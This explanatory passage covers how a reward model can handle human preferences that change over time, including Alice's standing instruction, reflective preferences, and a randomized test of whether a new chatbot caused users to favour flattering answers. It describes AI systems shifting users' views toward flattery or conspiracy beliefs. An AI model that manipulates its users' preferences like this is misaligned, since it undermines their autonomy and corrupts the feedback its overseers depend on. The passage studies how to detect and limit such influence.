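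The case for following earlier preferences over later ones is strongest when someone has deliberately asked the system to hold them to a plan, as Alice did. The learner should then record her request as a standing instruction and not let later ratings gradually weaken it. Applying this to every preference would hold people to views they have outgrown, so the instruction needs an expiry date or some way for Alice to revoke it after a delay.

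Others would have the reward model follow what people would want on reflection. Carroll and colleagues trace this idea to proposals such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's in 2004, to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can collect ratings from these hypothetical people, but a developer can approximate them by giving real raters more time, relevant facts and opposing arguments, then trusting the resulting ratings more than quick ones. The developer still has some influence over the result by choosing which facts and arguments to include.

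A developer can test whether the system caused a change in ratings. Suppose a random group of users keeps the old version of a chatbot for three months while others use the new one, and both groups rate the same pairs of answers before and after. If users of the new version go from preferring flattering answers 40% of the time to 55%, and the other group goes from 40% to 43%, the new version probably caused about 12 of the 15 points. The developer could then update the reward model to reflect the 3-point change and hold back the other 12 points until someone has reviewed them.

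The reviewer could ask whether people would have accepted the change beforehand. Users of a coding assistant who want long explanations while learning would probably agree that they will want shorter ones later, so the reward model can safely follow that change. Bob would not have agreed to become a conspiracy theorist. Diana, when tired, would not have agreed to the nudge either, so the test protects people from unwanted influence but also rules out some help they would later have been glad of.
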